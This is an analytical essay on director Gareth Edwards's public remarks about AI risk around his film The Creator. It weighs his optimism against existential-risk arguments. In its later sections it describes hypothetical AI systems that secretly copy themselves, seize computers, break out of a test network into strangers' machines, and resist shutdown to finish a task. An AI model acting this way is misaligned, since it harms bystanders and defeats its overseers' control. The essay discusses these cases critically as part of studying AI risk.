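# Gareth Edwards on AI risk and the 2023 AI boom

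## How a film about AI came out during the AI boom

Gareth Edwards is a British film director whose science fiction film *The Creator*, about a war between humans and artificial intelligence (AI), opened on 29 September 2023. ChatGPT had appeared ten months earlier, and reporters interviewing Edwards about the film also asked him whether real AI was dangerous. He mostly answered that AI was a disruptive tool that people would end up glad to have.

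Edwards came to directing through visual effects, which he made for the BBC on a computer in his bedroom, as he recalls in befores & afters' *We explained to the studio that we were going to do everything* (2023). His first feature, *Monsters* (2010), cost about $250,000, and he made all 250 of its effects shots himself. He then directed the studio films *Godzilla* (2014) and *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016), followed by *The Creator* and *Jurassic World Rebirth* (2025).

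The main action of *The Creator* takes place in 2070. Fifteen years earlier, a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles killed nearly a million people. The American government holds AI responsible, and most of the West has outlawed it. New Asia, a region covering the east and south of the continent, still lives alongside robots and simulants, which are robots with human faces that behave and feel like people. The United States hunts them from NOMAD, a space station that bombs targets on the ground. Joshua Taylor, a former special forces soldier who lost his family, an arm and a leg in the explosion, agrees to go into New Asia to find the architect of its AI and destroy a new weapon. The weapon turns out to be a simulant in the form of a small girl, whom he calls Alphie, and he can't bring himself to kill her.

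### From script to release

Edwards traces the film to a drive from Los Angeles to Iowa after he had finished *Rogue One*. In BFI's *Gareth Edwards on his futuristic AI war film The Creator*, he says he passed a factory with what looked like a Japanese logo and wondered whether it made robots. Then he pictured a robot stepping outside and seeing the sky for the first time. By the end of the drive he had the film in his head. He got its look, a war among paddy fields with robots on one side, from a trip to Vietnam during the writing.

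Edwards's interviews differ on when he began writing the film. He gave 2018 in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI nukes Hollywood in 'The Creator.'* (2023), and del Barco gave the same year in *He wrote this film before AI was a hot topic*, a report for American public radio. In Den of Geek's *The Creator Wants Us to Consider a Happier Future With AI* (2023), he put the first draft about four years before release, around 2019. Graham and Watson (2023), in the *Total Film* article *Gareth Edwards says The Creator now "feels more like a documentary"*, write that he and his co-writer Chris Weitz started in 2020. These dates are compatible if Edwards wrote alone before Weitz joined him. Whichever date is right, he chose his subject well before chatbots had a mass audience.

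The pandemic then delayed production. Pre-production began in Thailand in the autumn of 2021, according to Mottram in *Oren Soffer and Greig Fraser ASC ACS / The Creator*, and filming started in January 2022. The main shoot took about 80 days. Seastrom (2024) reports in *The Creator* that Edwards showed a three-hour cut, longer than the final film, to the effects company Industrial Light & Magic in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, after that cut was made. The film's story was therefore not a response to the events of 2023, although Edwards responded to them in interviews.

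On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Until then, existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, had been mostly a subject for specialists. Now it was in the news while Edwards was finishing a film in which Western governments try to wipe out AI because they fear it poses such a risk.

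In Hollywood, the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, on 14 July. Both unions wanted limits on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Actors particularly feared that studios would copy their likenesses without paying for them. The official trailer for *The Creator* came out three days into the actors' strike. SlashFilm's *Gareth Edwards Says The Creator Predicting 2023's AI Dilemma* (2023) pointed out that cinemas were by then showing a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain was an algorithm.

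The actors' strike kept the cast from promoting the film and left Edwards to do it almost alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that he felt "like a groom in an empty church at my own wedding". At the San Diego Comic-Con in July, he declared his support for the writers and actors and explained that directors were "contractually obliged" to be there. TheWrap used the remark in its headline, *Directors Say They Were ‘Contractually Obliged’ to Be at Comic-Con*. Because of the writers' strike, the radio station KCRW could have him on only as a director, according to Buss in *‘The Creator’ director Gareth Edwards on AI, Hollywood, and ‘Rogue One’ drama*. The writers settled two days before the film opened, and the actors stayed out until November. Edwards thought the unions' case was fair. In his reading, they were asking only for consent and compensation, not trying to ban AI.

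### "A total fluke"

Edwards told Graham and Watson in July 2023 that the film's match with the news was "a total fluke". When he began work on it, AI seemed to him about as far off as flying cars or living on the moon. He used it as an allegory for people who are different and for the way each side in a conflict fears the other. The film's 2070 setting soon embarrassed him. He told the Los Angeles Times that he should have picked "2024 or something", and on another occasion he said 2023.

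The way Edwards shot the film supports his account of it as an allegory. In Lucasfilm's *How Gareth Edwards and ILM's Jay Cooper Went DIY for The Creator*, he explains that he did not tell his performers which of them would become robots. He asked everyone to forget the science fiction and imagine a contemporary war film, then picked out the robots during the edit. The effects artists replaced mostly heads and arms, so a background robot panicking at a grenade is an extra with some machinery painted over him. This suits a story about prejudice very well, but it also means the film assumes its robots are conscious, which is what is most in doubt about real AI systems. Edwards was open about this, telling the Los Angeles Times that "AI in our movie was real people."

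Once the outsiders in his allegory were machines, Edwards found he had to deal with questions that don't arise about a human minority. How could anyone tell whether a machine was conscious? May its owners turn it off if they dislike what it does, and what if it objects? He and Weitz worked these questions into the script, and interviewers in 2023 wanted to discuss them more than any other part of the film.

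Graham and Watson, in an article published the day the actors' strike began, noted that Edwards would not discuss his personal feelings about AI. By late September he was discussing them freely. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was no more frightened of AI than when he wrote the film and had always been optimistic about the future, but that a script written in 2023 would have come out quite differently.

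### The Google engineer

Edwards said in many interviews that one piece of AI news did reach him during production. While being driven to the set one morning, he saw that someone had sent him an article about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine had published a long conversation in which the system produced statements about having feelings and being afraid of being switched off. Edwards normally spent the half-hour drive planning his shots, but he told the magazine Complex that he read the transcript that day instead and arrived with nothing planned. At the time, he thought he might be looking at a conscious machine, one that has experiences and wants things for itself. Google rejected Lemoine's claim and dismissed him the following month.

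The dates do not fit Edwards's statement to Complex that he was in the Thai jungle when he read the article about Lemoine. Buss also places him there. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 11 June 2022, and Lemoine posted the transcript the same day. Filming had ended on 30 May. Collider reported the wrap at the time from a post by the two cinematographers, and Seastrom (2024), in *On Location of ‘The Creator’ with ILM’s Andrew Roberts*, also puts it around May. Mottram describes the last ten days of the shoot as taking place at Pinewood Studios in England, so the main unit must have left Thailand about three weeks before Lemoine went public.

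Edwards may have been on a later trip. Seastrom says that Edwards led a very small crew through several Asian countries after the main shoot to pick up extra material, but gives no dates. Mottram mentions a small unit that visited Nepal, Japan and Cambodia, but does not mention Thailand. If one of these trips included a Thai location in the second half of June or later, the anecdote could be true as Edwards tells it. He could also have confused two memories, which would not be unusual a year later.

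The discrepancy matters mainly for how the transcript could have influenced the film. Buss writes that the ideas in the article overtook Edwards's original conception and led him to explore whether AI can feel. But by 11 June the actors had finished the scenes in which Joshua wonders whether Alphie can feel, so the transcript came too late to give Edwards that theme. It may have influenced the edit, and it clearly changed how soon he expected such machines.

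### The studio's question and the public mood

Edwards's main evidence that opinion had turned against AI is a script note he kept getting from readers at the studio, who could not see why anyone would ban something so useful. He told this story to at least six interviewers, with slightly different timing. He told del Barco that the note came when he pitched the film, Den of Geek that it came after the first draft, and the BFI that he spent all of pre-production trying to satisfy it. In response, he and Weitz built the film's first ten minutes to show why a country might turn on AI.

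By the time the film opened, Edwards told Den of Geek, people came to the cinema with "a hatred of A.I." as their default and watched with their arms crossed. He thought this helped, because the film begins with a case against the machines and then asks the audience to change sides, and audiences in 2023 already held the view he wanted them to start with. Every version of this story comes from Edwards, who was promoting the film and had some reason to favour an account in which real events caught up with his script. Still, the versions agree on the substance, and the film's opening does work hard to justify the ban on AI.

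He drew a similar lesson from a publicity stunt. On 10 September 2023, people dressed as the film's robots sat in the crowd at a game between the Los Angeles Chargers and the Miami Dolphins. The television station KIRO 7 (2023) reported that they caused many double takes. When Watson (2023) asked about the stunt in *Gareth Edwards’ new sci-fi epic The Creator*, Edwards spoke of "a very aggressive reaction" and wondered whether people would treat AI this way once it had a human form. This is thin evidence, because he was relying on some commentary that someone had sent him, and spectators may be uneasy sitting near silent figures with holes through their heads for reasons that have little to do with AI.

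Polls give a better check. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023, the month before the film opened, 52% were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Edwards was right that the mood had darkened and about when it happened.

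Edwards exaggerated how far public opinion had turned against AI. In August 2023, more than a third of Pew's respondents were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and concern is much milder than hatred. Young adults were less worried, with 42% of those under 30 more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. About half the audience on the opening weekend of *The Creator* was between 18 and 34, so a fair number of viewers probably weren't hostile to AI.

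Pew's earlier figures cast some doubt on the enthusiasm Edwards remembers from before the boom. In November 2021, while he was preparing the shoot in Thailand, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, and only 18% were more excited than concerned. The studio readers who found a ban unthinkable seem to have been more optimistic about AI than the public. Some of the change Edwards noticed may have been specific to Hollywood, as writers and actors discovered that the technology affected their jobs. Public concern continued after the strikes ended. In June 2025, Pew found 50% of Americans more concerned than excited, almost the same share as in the summer before *The Creator* opened.

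## Edwards's case that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet

Most interviewers in 2023 asked Edwards some version of whether people were right to fear AI. The interviewer in Looper's *The Creator's Gareth Edwards Debates AI, Evil And The Robo-Apocalypse* mentioned "all this concern and even panic about AI" and asked where he thought it was leading us. In Fandom's *Gareth Edwards on His Approach to Artificial Life and Future Tech* (2023), Eric Goldman brought up "the existential threat that AI could replace us", whether at work or "actually in life", and asked how much he thought it resonated.

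Edwards gave both interviewers nearly the same answer. Electricity, computers and the internet each disrupted almost every industry, but people got through it, and hardly anyone would now choose to live without these technologies. He saw AI as the same kind of technology, one that would cause a lot of trouble at first but that people would later be glad to have. He told Goldman that if you asked people whether they wished there were no computers or no electricity, they would say no, and he expected them to give the same answer about AI in 50 years.

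He also used the comparison to play down alarm about AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that each of the earlier technologies had aroused a "massive fear" that it would destroy everyone's jobs and make the world worse. If people were that frightened of electricity and were wrong, fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Edwards was answering the part of Goldman's question about work. He said much less about whether AI could replace people in life. He distinguished ChatGPT from a machine with desires of its own, and acknowledged that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) might come sooner than anyone had anticipated. He then returned to the "incredible tool" that he thought was people's immediate worry.

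Edwards qualified his optimism. He told Looper that anyone who tries to predict AI will look like an idiot within a year or even six months, because its pace has shocked the people who build it. At Comic-Con that July, he had said that AI "might put the Internet to shame" in how much it changed people's lives, but that nobody could tell how it would play out, as Fowler reports in *Rogue One's Gareth Edwards on His Sci-fi Epic, The Creator*. This uncertainty is hard to square with a forecast for 50 years ahead, though it doesn't quite contradict it. As with the stock market, long-run trends can be easier to predict than short-term changes. But the record of past technologies supports the forecast only if AI is like them, and a pace that shocks its own builders is some reason to doubt that it is.

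His other qualification was that AI calls for care about who gets access to it. He told Goldman that when you invent a gun, you don't start handing out guns to everybody. By then OpenAI had been offering ChatGPT free to the public for ten months.

### Jobs and the imitation Hans Zimmer

In a scene in *The Creator*, a television journalist warns that AIs want people's jobs. Edwards, who thought Weitz might have written the line in 2019, disagreed with it. "I don't think AI wants our jobs at all," he said on a Hollywood Reporter podcast. The Indian news agency ANI (2023) reported the remarks on 7 October, and they also appeared in DT Next's *Don't think AI wants our jobs*. ChatGPT did not seem to him to want anything.

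That is probably true of ChatGPT, but it is not much comfort to someone who might lose work to it. Power looms had no intentions either, but handloom weavers lost work to them because mill owners wanted cheaper cloth. The writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 were worried about what studios wanted.

In a live interview for MIT Technology Review's *A Disney director tried—and failed—to use an AI Hans Zimmer* (2023), Edwards said that the people who would be okay were those who accepted the breakthrough, learned it and tried to use it as a tool. He remembered people calling Photoshop "sacrilegious" when it came out, and thought it had since created many opportunities for artists. This is sensible advice for one person, but it leaves open how many people will be okay. If one illustrator with the new tool can do the work of five, four of them may still be short of work even if all five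 learn it.

Edwards had already tried AI himself while planning the soundtrack of *The Creator*. He asked an AI music company, which he didn't name, for a track in the style of the well-known film composer Hans Zimmer. Part of him wanted to score the whole film this way, credit an invented composer and reveal the trick afterwards. He thought the track was "pretty damn good", perhaps 7 out of 10. But he said you go to Zimmer for 10 out of 10, so he hired him and played him the imitation. Edwards said Zimmer found it amusing, but MIT Technology Review couldn't reach Zimmer to confirm this.

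Edwards concluded that AI lacks taste and that creative people should therefore use it instead of fearing it. One track is too little evidence for that, especially since he rated it himself and knew where it came from. Henry Ajder, an expert in generative AI, told the magazine that simple AI music was already hard to tell from human work and that a long piece in Zimmer's manner was a much harder test. The trial also raises a different worry. Edwards had a budget of about $80 million and could afford a 10. A director with less money might happily take the 7, and a composer who would have been paid modestly to write a decent score would lose the job.

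The same gap weakens his argument about films as a whole. He told the Los Angeles Times that films made with AI would be either "mediocre rubbish", and so no threat to anyone, or phenomenal, and everyone would want to see them. His own experiment produced something in between. Mediocre work can threaten good work if it costs almost nothing to make. He came close to this point at Comic-Con, where he wondered whether *Star Wars* would still be special if everyone could make it in a bedroom.

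His hopes for filmmaking have an obvious source in his own career, which benefited greatly from an earlier wave of disruption. He learned visual effects on a computer in a bedroom, and working that way let him make *Monsters* so cheaply. He compared AI to the electric guitar, which let teenagers form bands in garages and, he said, gave the world rock and roll.

### Does the comparison hold?

Edwards compares AI mainly with technologies that people decided to keep. Governments eventually banned other useful inventions, including leaded petrol, because it poisoned people, and the CFC gases in refrigerators and aerosols, because they damaged the ozone layer. Looking only at the successes makes it seem that new technologies always turn out well.

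Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Edwards's argument, and it is strange that he leaves them out when his film shows one destroying Los Angeles. Nobody can uninvent them, but that doesn't mean people are glad to have them. Some historians credit them with preventing a third world war, while others think the world has avoided nuclear war several times by luck. The question is still unsettled after eighty years, and what safety there is has come from treaties, inspections and guarded stockpiles as well as from people getting used to the weapons.

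His test, whether people would want to go back, is also easier to pass than it looks. After a few decades a society comes to depend on a technology, so a refusal to give it up may show dependence as much as benefit. Only survivors can answer, which hardly matters for electricity because it has killed a tiny share of the people who use it. But if a technology might kill everyone, the test would miss that outcome, because nobody would be left to ask in 50 years.

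Edwards came closest to addressing this in the Los Angeles Times. He said that if he offered Americans AI and told them it would kill 40,000 people a year, they would tell him to forget it. Yet car crashes kill about that many Americans annually, and people keep their cars because the advantages are so strong. He was sure that AI would cause deaths too, and doubted that anything short of a horror on the scale of 11 September would make people reconsider. Although he is an optimist, he said, "I don't have much hope that we're going to stop it." His argument is a prediction about what people will accept, and it leaves open whether they would be right to accept it.

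The history of the car supports regulation more than patience. In 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By 2023 the figure was below 1.3. Better roads and medicine account for part of the fall, but so do compulsory seat belts, crash standards and drink-driving laws. Similarly, where guns are hard to get, it is usually because of legislation, such as the British ban on most handguns that followed the Dunblane school shooting. Edwards's phrase "we just have to be careful" leaves out the part that lawmakers played.

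In the same interview he made a much darker comparison. He had visited leading AI people at several technology companies and tried to get predictions from them. They were reasonably optimistic, but none was completely sure. He said it was like a "weird game of Russian roulette" in which five of the bullets win you the lottery and one kills you, and "it looks like they're going to gamble anyway".

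He can't have meant one in six as an estimate, but the two comparisons describe very different risks. Forty thousand road deaths a year is about one American in 8,000, and because the crashes happen separately, engineers and lawmakers can learn from each of them. Someone who loses at Russian roulette can't learn from it, and with AI, a few companies would be taking that risk for everyone else. Edwards's advice to expect bumps and be careful is reasonable if AI is like the car, but if it is like the revolver, the obvious advice is not to go ahead until somebody has checked that it is safe. He never explained why he preferred the first comparison.

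### The scholarly version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar but more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also cite electricity and the internet as precedents, and they don't use "normal" to mean minor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

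Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products with those methods, and getting people and firms to adopt the products. Each happens on its own timescale. A laboratory may produce a much better model in months, while hospitals or courts take years to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which gives institutions time to respond.

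Edwards would probably agree with most of this, but he differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on what makes things turn out well. He tends to speak as if the disruption will settle by itself. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality, unless institutions address them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

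They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate the probability of other outcomes. That is a fair way to write about the future of the economy, but it doesn't address the worst case. In Edwards's game of roulette, the median outcome is winning the lottery, which leaves out the risk of losing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the impacts of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection also applies to Edwards, who predicts a bumpy but gradual start, because one would also see such a start in the early years of something quite unlike electricity.

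Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want many defences against AI risks, above all resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. One reason, which bears on Edwards's remark about guns, is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a plan that depends on not handing them out is unlikely to be enough.

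AI agents are the best reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Electricity can kill, but it doesn't pursue goals or look for ways around obstacles. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a practice network that someone has mistakenly left connected to the internet. The agent could go on to break into a stranger's computers, without any malice, because they offered a way to finish the task.

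Someone can take this seriously without believing in robot uprisings. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer in eight copyright cases against AI companies, complains that warnings about AI rely too heavily on science fiction, but he accepts that systems hacking their way out of their containers is "already happening". He has long thought that a catastrophe is more likely to come from a failure of alignment, in which a system doesn't pursue what its makers and users intend, than from a malignant machine.

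A defender of the normal-technology view could answer that a person left the connection open, and that better containment is ordinary safety engineering. Kapoor and colleagues add that agents remain weak at open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. But they also say agents have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, and breaking into a computer is such a task. Such a break-out wouldn't mean people had lost control of AI, but keeping control of an agent includes anticipating what it will choose to do, which electrical engineers never had to do with electricity.

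### His later remarks

Edwards has kept his view as the tools have improved. In Film Stories' *Director Gareth Edwards on how he filmed its ending* (2025), he said that AI would ultimately liberate storytelling after "a bumpy ride". He also cited a new precedent, word processors, which he had heard journalists were once banned from using. He still found ChatGPT uncreative, and compared working with it to rolling dice in the hope of a six and getting the average.

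He was a little more guarded about the larger picture. People "end up as a [species] walking off cliffs without stopping ourselves quite often", he said, so "we've got to keep our eye on it". He then returned to the comparison, this time saying that if AI is a tool like a camera or a computer, it all works itself out in the end. Most of his argument depends on that condition, and he didn't say how anyone would find out whether it is true.

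On 28 May 2026 he spoke at AI on the Lot, an Amazon event near Los Angeles, and sounded much less guarded. According to BANG Premier's *Gareth Edwards 'excited' about AI's impact on movies* (2026), he told the audience that generative AI "might be up there with the camera" and would be better than computer-generated effects. He wanted to make a film partly with it but had held off because the tools changed every three months. As in 2023, he refused to forecast, saying anyone who claimed to know exactly what the next five years would bring was "just a liar".

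He also said that AI had no taste but was a genius at helping, and compared it to "a second-unit director who is a billionaire on acid". It would do anything he asked, but would sometimes go crazy or ignore his notes and do something different. He found this worth putting up with, and on a film it may well be, since a director can throw the result away. But the comparison fits poorly with his case that AI is a tool, because it describes a colleague who sometimes ignores instructions, and nobody describes a camera that way.

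Gizmodo's *‘Star Wars’ and ‘Jurassic World’ Director Gareth Edwards Is All for AI* questioned where the system gets its ideas and whether it was stealing them from films like Edwards's own *Monsters*. Edwards had said that he would use AI only to discover what a film should be, before making it his own, but Gizmodo doubted that the use would stop there. Steven Spielberg, an executive producer of Edwards's *Jurassic World Rebirth*, favors almost the opposite use of AI. BANG Premier reports that he would let it find locations but doesn't want it telling him how to write dialogue or where to put the camera.

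TechSpot observed that most of Hollywood does not share Edwards's enthusiasm. George Lucas does, and he defends AI with the same kind of historical comparison. In PC Gamer's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like rejecting cars* (2026), Lucas imitates a horse-and-buggy supporter complaining that cars break down, need petrol and will soon be turned into tanks and kill people. He meant the complaints to sound foolish, but armies did build tanks, and cars still kill about 40,000 Americans a year.

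## Whether a conscious machine would turn on its makers

Edwards was discussing jobs when he said, in podcast remarks carried by DT Next, that ChatGPT "seems to not want anything". He made the same distinction when discussing danger, telling Goldman that ChatGPT was different from "an actual consciousness with its own desires and wants", which he thought might arrive sooner than anyone had anticipated. In May 2026, according to BANG Premier, he still called generative AI "so clearly a tool".

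This gives Edwards two separate answers about danger, and he could be right about ChatGPT and wrong about conscious machines, or the reverse. If a system wants nothing, the danger comes from people who misuse it or are careless with it, so he can compare it with electricity. The comparison doesn't help with a machine that has desires, because the machine might want something its owners don't. The danger then depends on what it wants, and Edwards thinks it would have little reason to want us dead.

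Some systems fit neither answer, because a system can have goals without being conscious. A chess program works towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's plans, though hardly anyone thinks it experiences anything. The term AGI describes what a system can do, not whether it feels, though Edwards also spoke of it as if it meant a conscious machine. A system could be as capable as any person and pursue a goal for months without having any feelings about its makers. Much of the writing on existential risk is about systems like that.

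### The parent argument

Edwards gave his fullest answer about conscious machines to Den of Geek, and he began with religion. People want to know who made them and what happens when they die. An AI would already know, he said: we made it, and when it dies it just switches off. That makes us "kind of like their god", and also like their parents. His argument has four premises, the last of which he left unsaid:

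1. Humans would be like parents to a conscious machine, because they made it.
2. The machine would know who its makers were.
3. A sentient being smarter than us would probably not hate those who brought it into existence.
4. It would destroy us only if it hated us.

It follows that the machine would probably not destroy us. Edwards said only that he was "not so sure" such a being would feel any real hate. This is a reasonable reply to films in which a computer becomes conscious and immediately declares war on humanity, since becoming conscious doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to hate.

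The comparison with parents is weaker than it sounds because children's attachment has an evolutionary history that a machine need not share. The psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that infants evolved to stay close to their caregivers because those who did were more likely to survive. Engineers might try to build something similar into a machine, but they can't assume it will appear along with intelligence. Even in humans, attachment depends more on care than on origin. Adopted children love the people who raised them, and someone who learns the name of an absent biological father may feel nothing for him. Knowing that we made it would therefore do little to make a machine fond of us.

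Edwards doubted that the care would be good. He told the BFI that from the perspective of the robots in *The Creator*, "we are pretty bad", because we enslave them and don't treat them as equals. A child whose parent put them to work for life would have little reason to be grateful. The two remarks are compatible if people treat conscious machines well, but then the good treatment would keep people safe, and having made the machines would add very little protection.

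It is also unclear how many people a conscious machine would be grateful to. Edwards told Empire that the Creator is the robots' "God" and the person the Americans are trying to kill. According to TheWrap, robots in the film cannot harm their creator. That protects one woman, while other robots shoot at American soldiers. The restriction also sounds more like a rule than gratitude, and a machine that loved its maker wouldn't need it. A real machine might be fond of a few hundred engineers at one company and feel nothing for everyone else.

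### Harm without hatred

Edwards implicitly assumed that a machine would destroy us only if it hated us, an assumption most researchers on existential risk would reject. The 2023 extinction statement does not explain how AI might kill everyone, but the best-known argument that it could does not depend on the machine hating us.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless their designers prevented it, capable systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, stop people from changing their goals and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He wrote that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines.

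In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined a similar argument with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. If that is right, being smarter than us would not make a machine kinder, and Edwards has less reason to expect goodwill.

Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year, and one computer produces a trillion digits a day. If the operators switch it off after the first day, the total is one trillion. If it secretly copies itself to another computer and carries on, the total is 365 trillion. If it takes over a thousand computers for the year, the total is 365,000 trillion. A system that compares plans only by the number of digits will choose the thousand computers, even if a hospital needs some of them to treat patients.

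Bostrom's more famous example is a machine that uses up everything else to make paperclips. Gresham College (2025) describes it as "a benign entity simply following our instructions". "Benign" is too generous, since the machine wipes out humanity, but it is true that the machine has no ill will toward anyone.

Edwards told the BFI that the most interesting drama is like two trains heading for each other, where each is "totally right" from its own side and has no reason to stop. He said much the same to Looper, adding that nobody thinks they are the bad guy. He was thinking of people and humanlike robots, and he didn't apply the idea to his own forecast. But if two sides can destroy each other without either being wicked, a machine's lack of hatred does little to guarantee that people would be safe from it.

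Edwards's best reply is that nobody has to build a machine that cares only about digits of pi. Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, and doesn't show that dangerous ones are likely. Companies train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, then to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. A conscious machine that began this way might understand what people value and come to value it too. It would know that someone who asks for digits of pi doesn't want a hospital to lose its computers. The comparison with parents would then rest on upbringing instead of gratitude. Edwards came close to this argument in Film Stories, where he said that Alphie, the robot child, wins out because she hasn't learned to hate.

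This reply makes the pi calculator seem rather artificial, but it doesn't remove the danger. A machine could understand what people want without caring about it, as a swindler does. The upbringing also has to work, which is the alignment problem, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether it has. At the end of the film Alphie, who can now control electronic devices, smiles at a crowd of robots that reveres her, and the smile could be kind or sinister. Some people in the edit suite were frightened and asked Edwards whether he was saying that AI would take over. He told TheWrap, in *‘The Creator’ Director Gareth Edwards Answers All Your Burning Questions*, that he reads the ending as happy but liked hearing that others thought humanity might have been tricked.

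An agent sent to break into a practice network could have had all of this training and still go on to break into a stranger's computers, because that helped it finish the task. It would not be acting out of hostility toward the stranger, so a developer who watched only for hostility would miss the problem.

### Consciousness and the off switch

Edwards never claimed to know how to recognise a conscious machine. He asked Den of Geek "how could you ever prove something was alive or not?", and Graham and Watson record him asking whether it even matters. After reading what Google's chatbot wrote, he had briefly thought it might be conscious. But people have written a great deal about fear and loneliness, and a model trained on their writing can produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything.

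Human sympathy isn't a reliable test either. Del Barco reports that experiments on empathy inspired Edwards, including one by the robot ethicist Kate Darling. Darling had groups of people name toy robot dinosaurs, play with them and put on a fashion show. After about an hour she brought out a hammer, a hatchet and a knife and told everyone to torture and kill the robots. They couldn't bear to, though nobody there had reason to think the toys could suffer. One man took the hatchet to a dinosaur only after she threatened to destroy them all, and the room then fell silent for a moment, half in jest.

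Edwards's designers encountered the same instinct when they worked on the simulants. He told Goldman that when they removed the throat and left only a face, it felt like a decapitated person. When they put back the skin running down to the collar, his reaction became "I like that person now," although the skin gave him no information about what went on inside the character.

Researchers have tried to do better by looking at how systems work. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which came out the month before the film, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of features from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against it. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method can't prove whether a system is conscious, since the theories disagree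 and might all be wrong, but it is less easily fooled than a judgment based on sympathy.

A program that seizes a thousand computers to calculate pi is just as dangerous if it feels nothing, but consciousness may be decisive for what people owe a machine. Edwards wondered whether making an AI "do a million things" amounts to enslaving it. By his own account, ChatGPT has no wishes to override, so the word hardly applies. It would apply much better to a machine with its own desires, especially if a company had built it to work without pay and could delete it for refusing.

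He was just as unsure about switching one off. Watson quotes him asking, on behalf of the film's hero, whether it would be murder or "just like closing a laptop". The comparison is useful because a closed laptop can be opened again. If someone stops a conscious program but keeps a complete copy, the program may be able to resume later, so stopping it would be more like anaesthetising it than killing it. Erasing every copy would be much closer to killing it.

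Edwards also asked del Barco what happens if the machine doesn't want to be turned off. A system might resist because it fears death or, as Omohundro argued, only because it can't finish its task once it has stopped, so resistance alone would not show that it is conscious. Its owners may need to turn it off to protect people if its goals are wrong, but doing so may wrong the machine if it is conscious. Edwards left this open, and philosophers haven't settled it either.

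Edwards has also said he fears that if AI is alive, its existence would be the worst imaginable, a hell on earth. The harm to the machines could be very large, because a company can run thousands of copies of one system at once. This also counts against the parent argument, since a machine would have good reason to resent makers who gave it such a life.

### The joke about being spared

Edwards often followed his optimism about AI with a joke. He told Looper he was saying he was optimistic so that, "come the robo-apocalypse, I will be spared." At a press conference covered by Laughing Place, he laughed as he said that the machines would have the recording and he wouldn't be "enslaved like you guys". He told del Barco that he was polite to Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT for the same reason, which was also more or less why he had made the film.

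Edwards also remarks, in Balfour's *Gareth Edwards*, that humanity might get wiped out but that he got to make his dream film, "so everyone wins". In *Q&A with Director Gareth Edwards*, Kadner looked forward to seeing what Edwards would do next with the new tools, and Edwards replied, "Probably get killed by them." Kadner protested that the machines would love him for making a pro-AI film, and Edwards immediately agreed that he was going to be saved.

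None of this shows that he expected an uprising. He used almost the same words with several interviewers in the weeks around the film's release, as people do with a joke that gets a laugh. He could have told it whether he thought a robot takeover was ridiculous or seriously worried about one.

The joke let him avoid some questions. When Collider asked him in early 2024 whether he was nervous about AI in Hollywood, he said he wasn't nervous at all, because when AI "kills everyone" it would leave him alone. He then talked about how exciting the tools would be for young filmmakers, and admitted that he might be out of a job himself. He didn't say how likely he thought AI was to kill everyone. In a later remark, reported in ComicBook.com's *Underrated Sci-Fi Movie Creator Surprisingly Backs AI in Film-Making*, he made fun of the fear itself, saying that people weren't supposed to speak well of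 AI because it was "the dark robot overlord that will kill us all".

The joke also contradicts the parent argument. In the joke, the robots kill or enslave the species that made them and spare only Edwards, because he understood and sympathized with them. That is closer to what he told the BFI about robots resenting their treatment than to what he told Den of Geek about parents.

His serious remarks are better evidence of what he believes. His comparison with Russian roulette in the Los Angeles Times suggests that he thought the danger was real, despite his optimism.

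## The nuclear blast in The Creator and who is to blame for it

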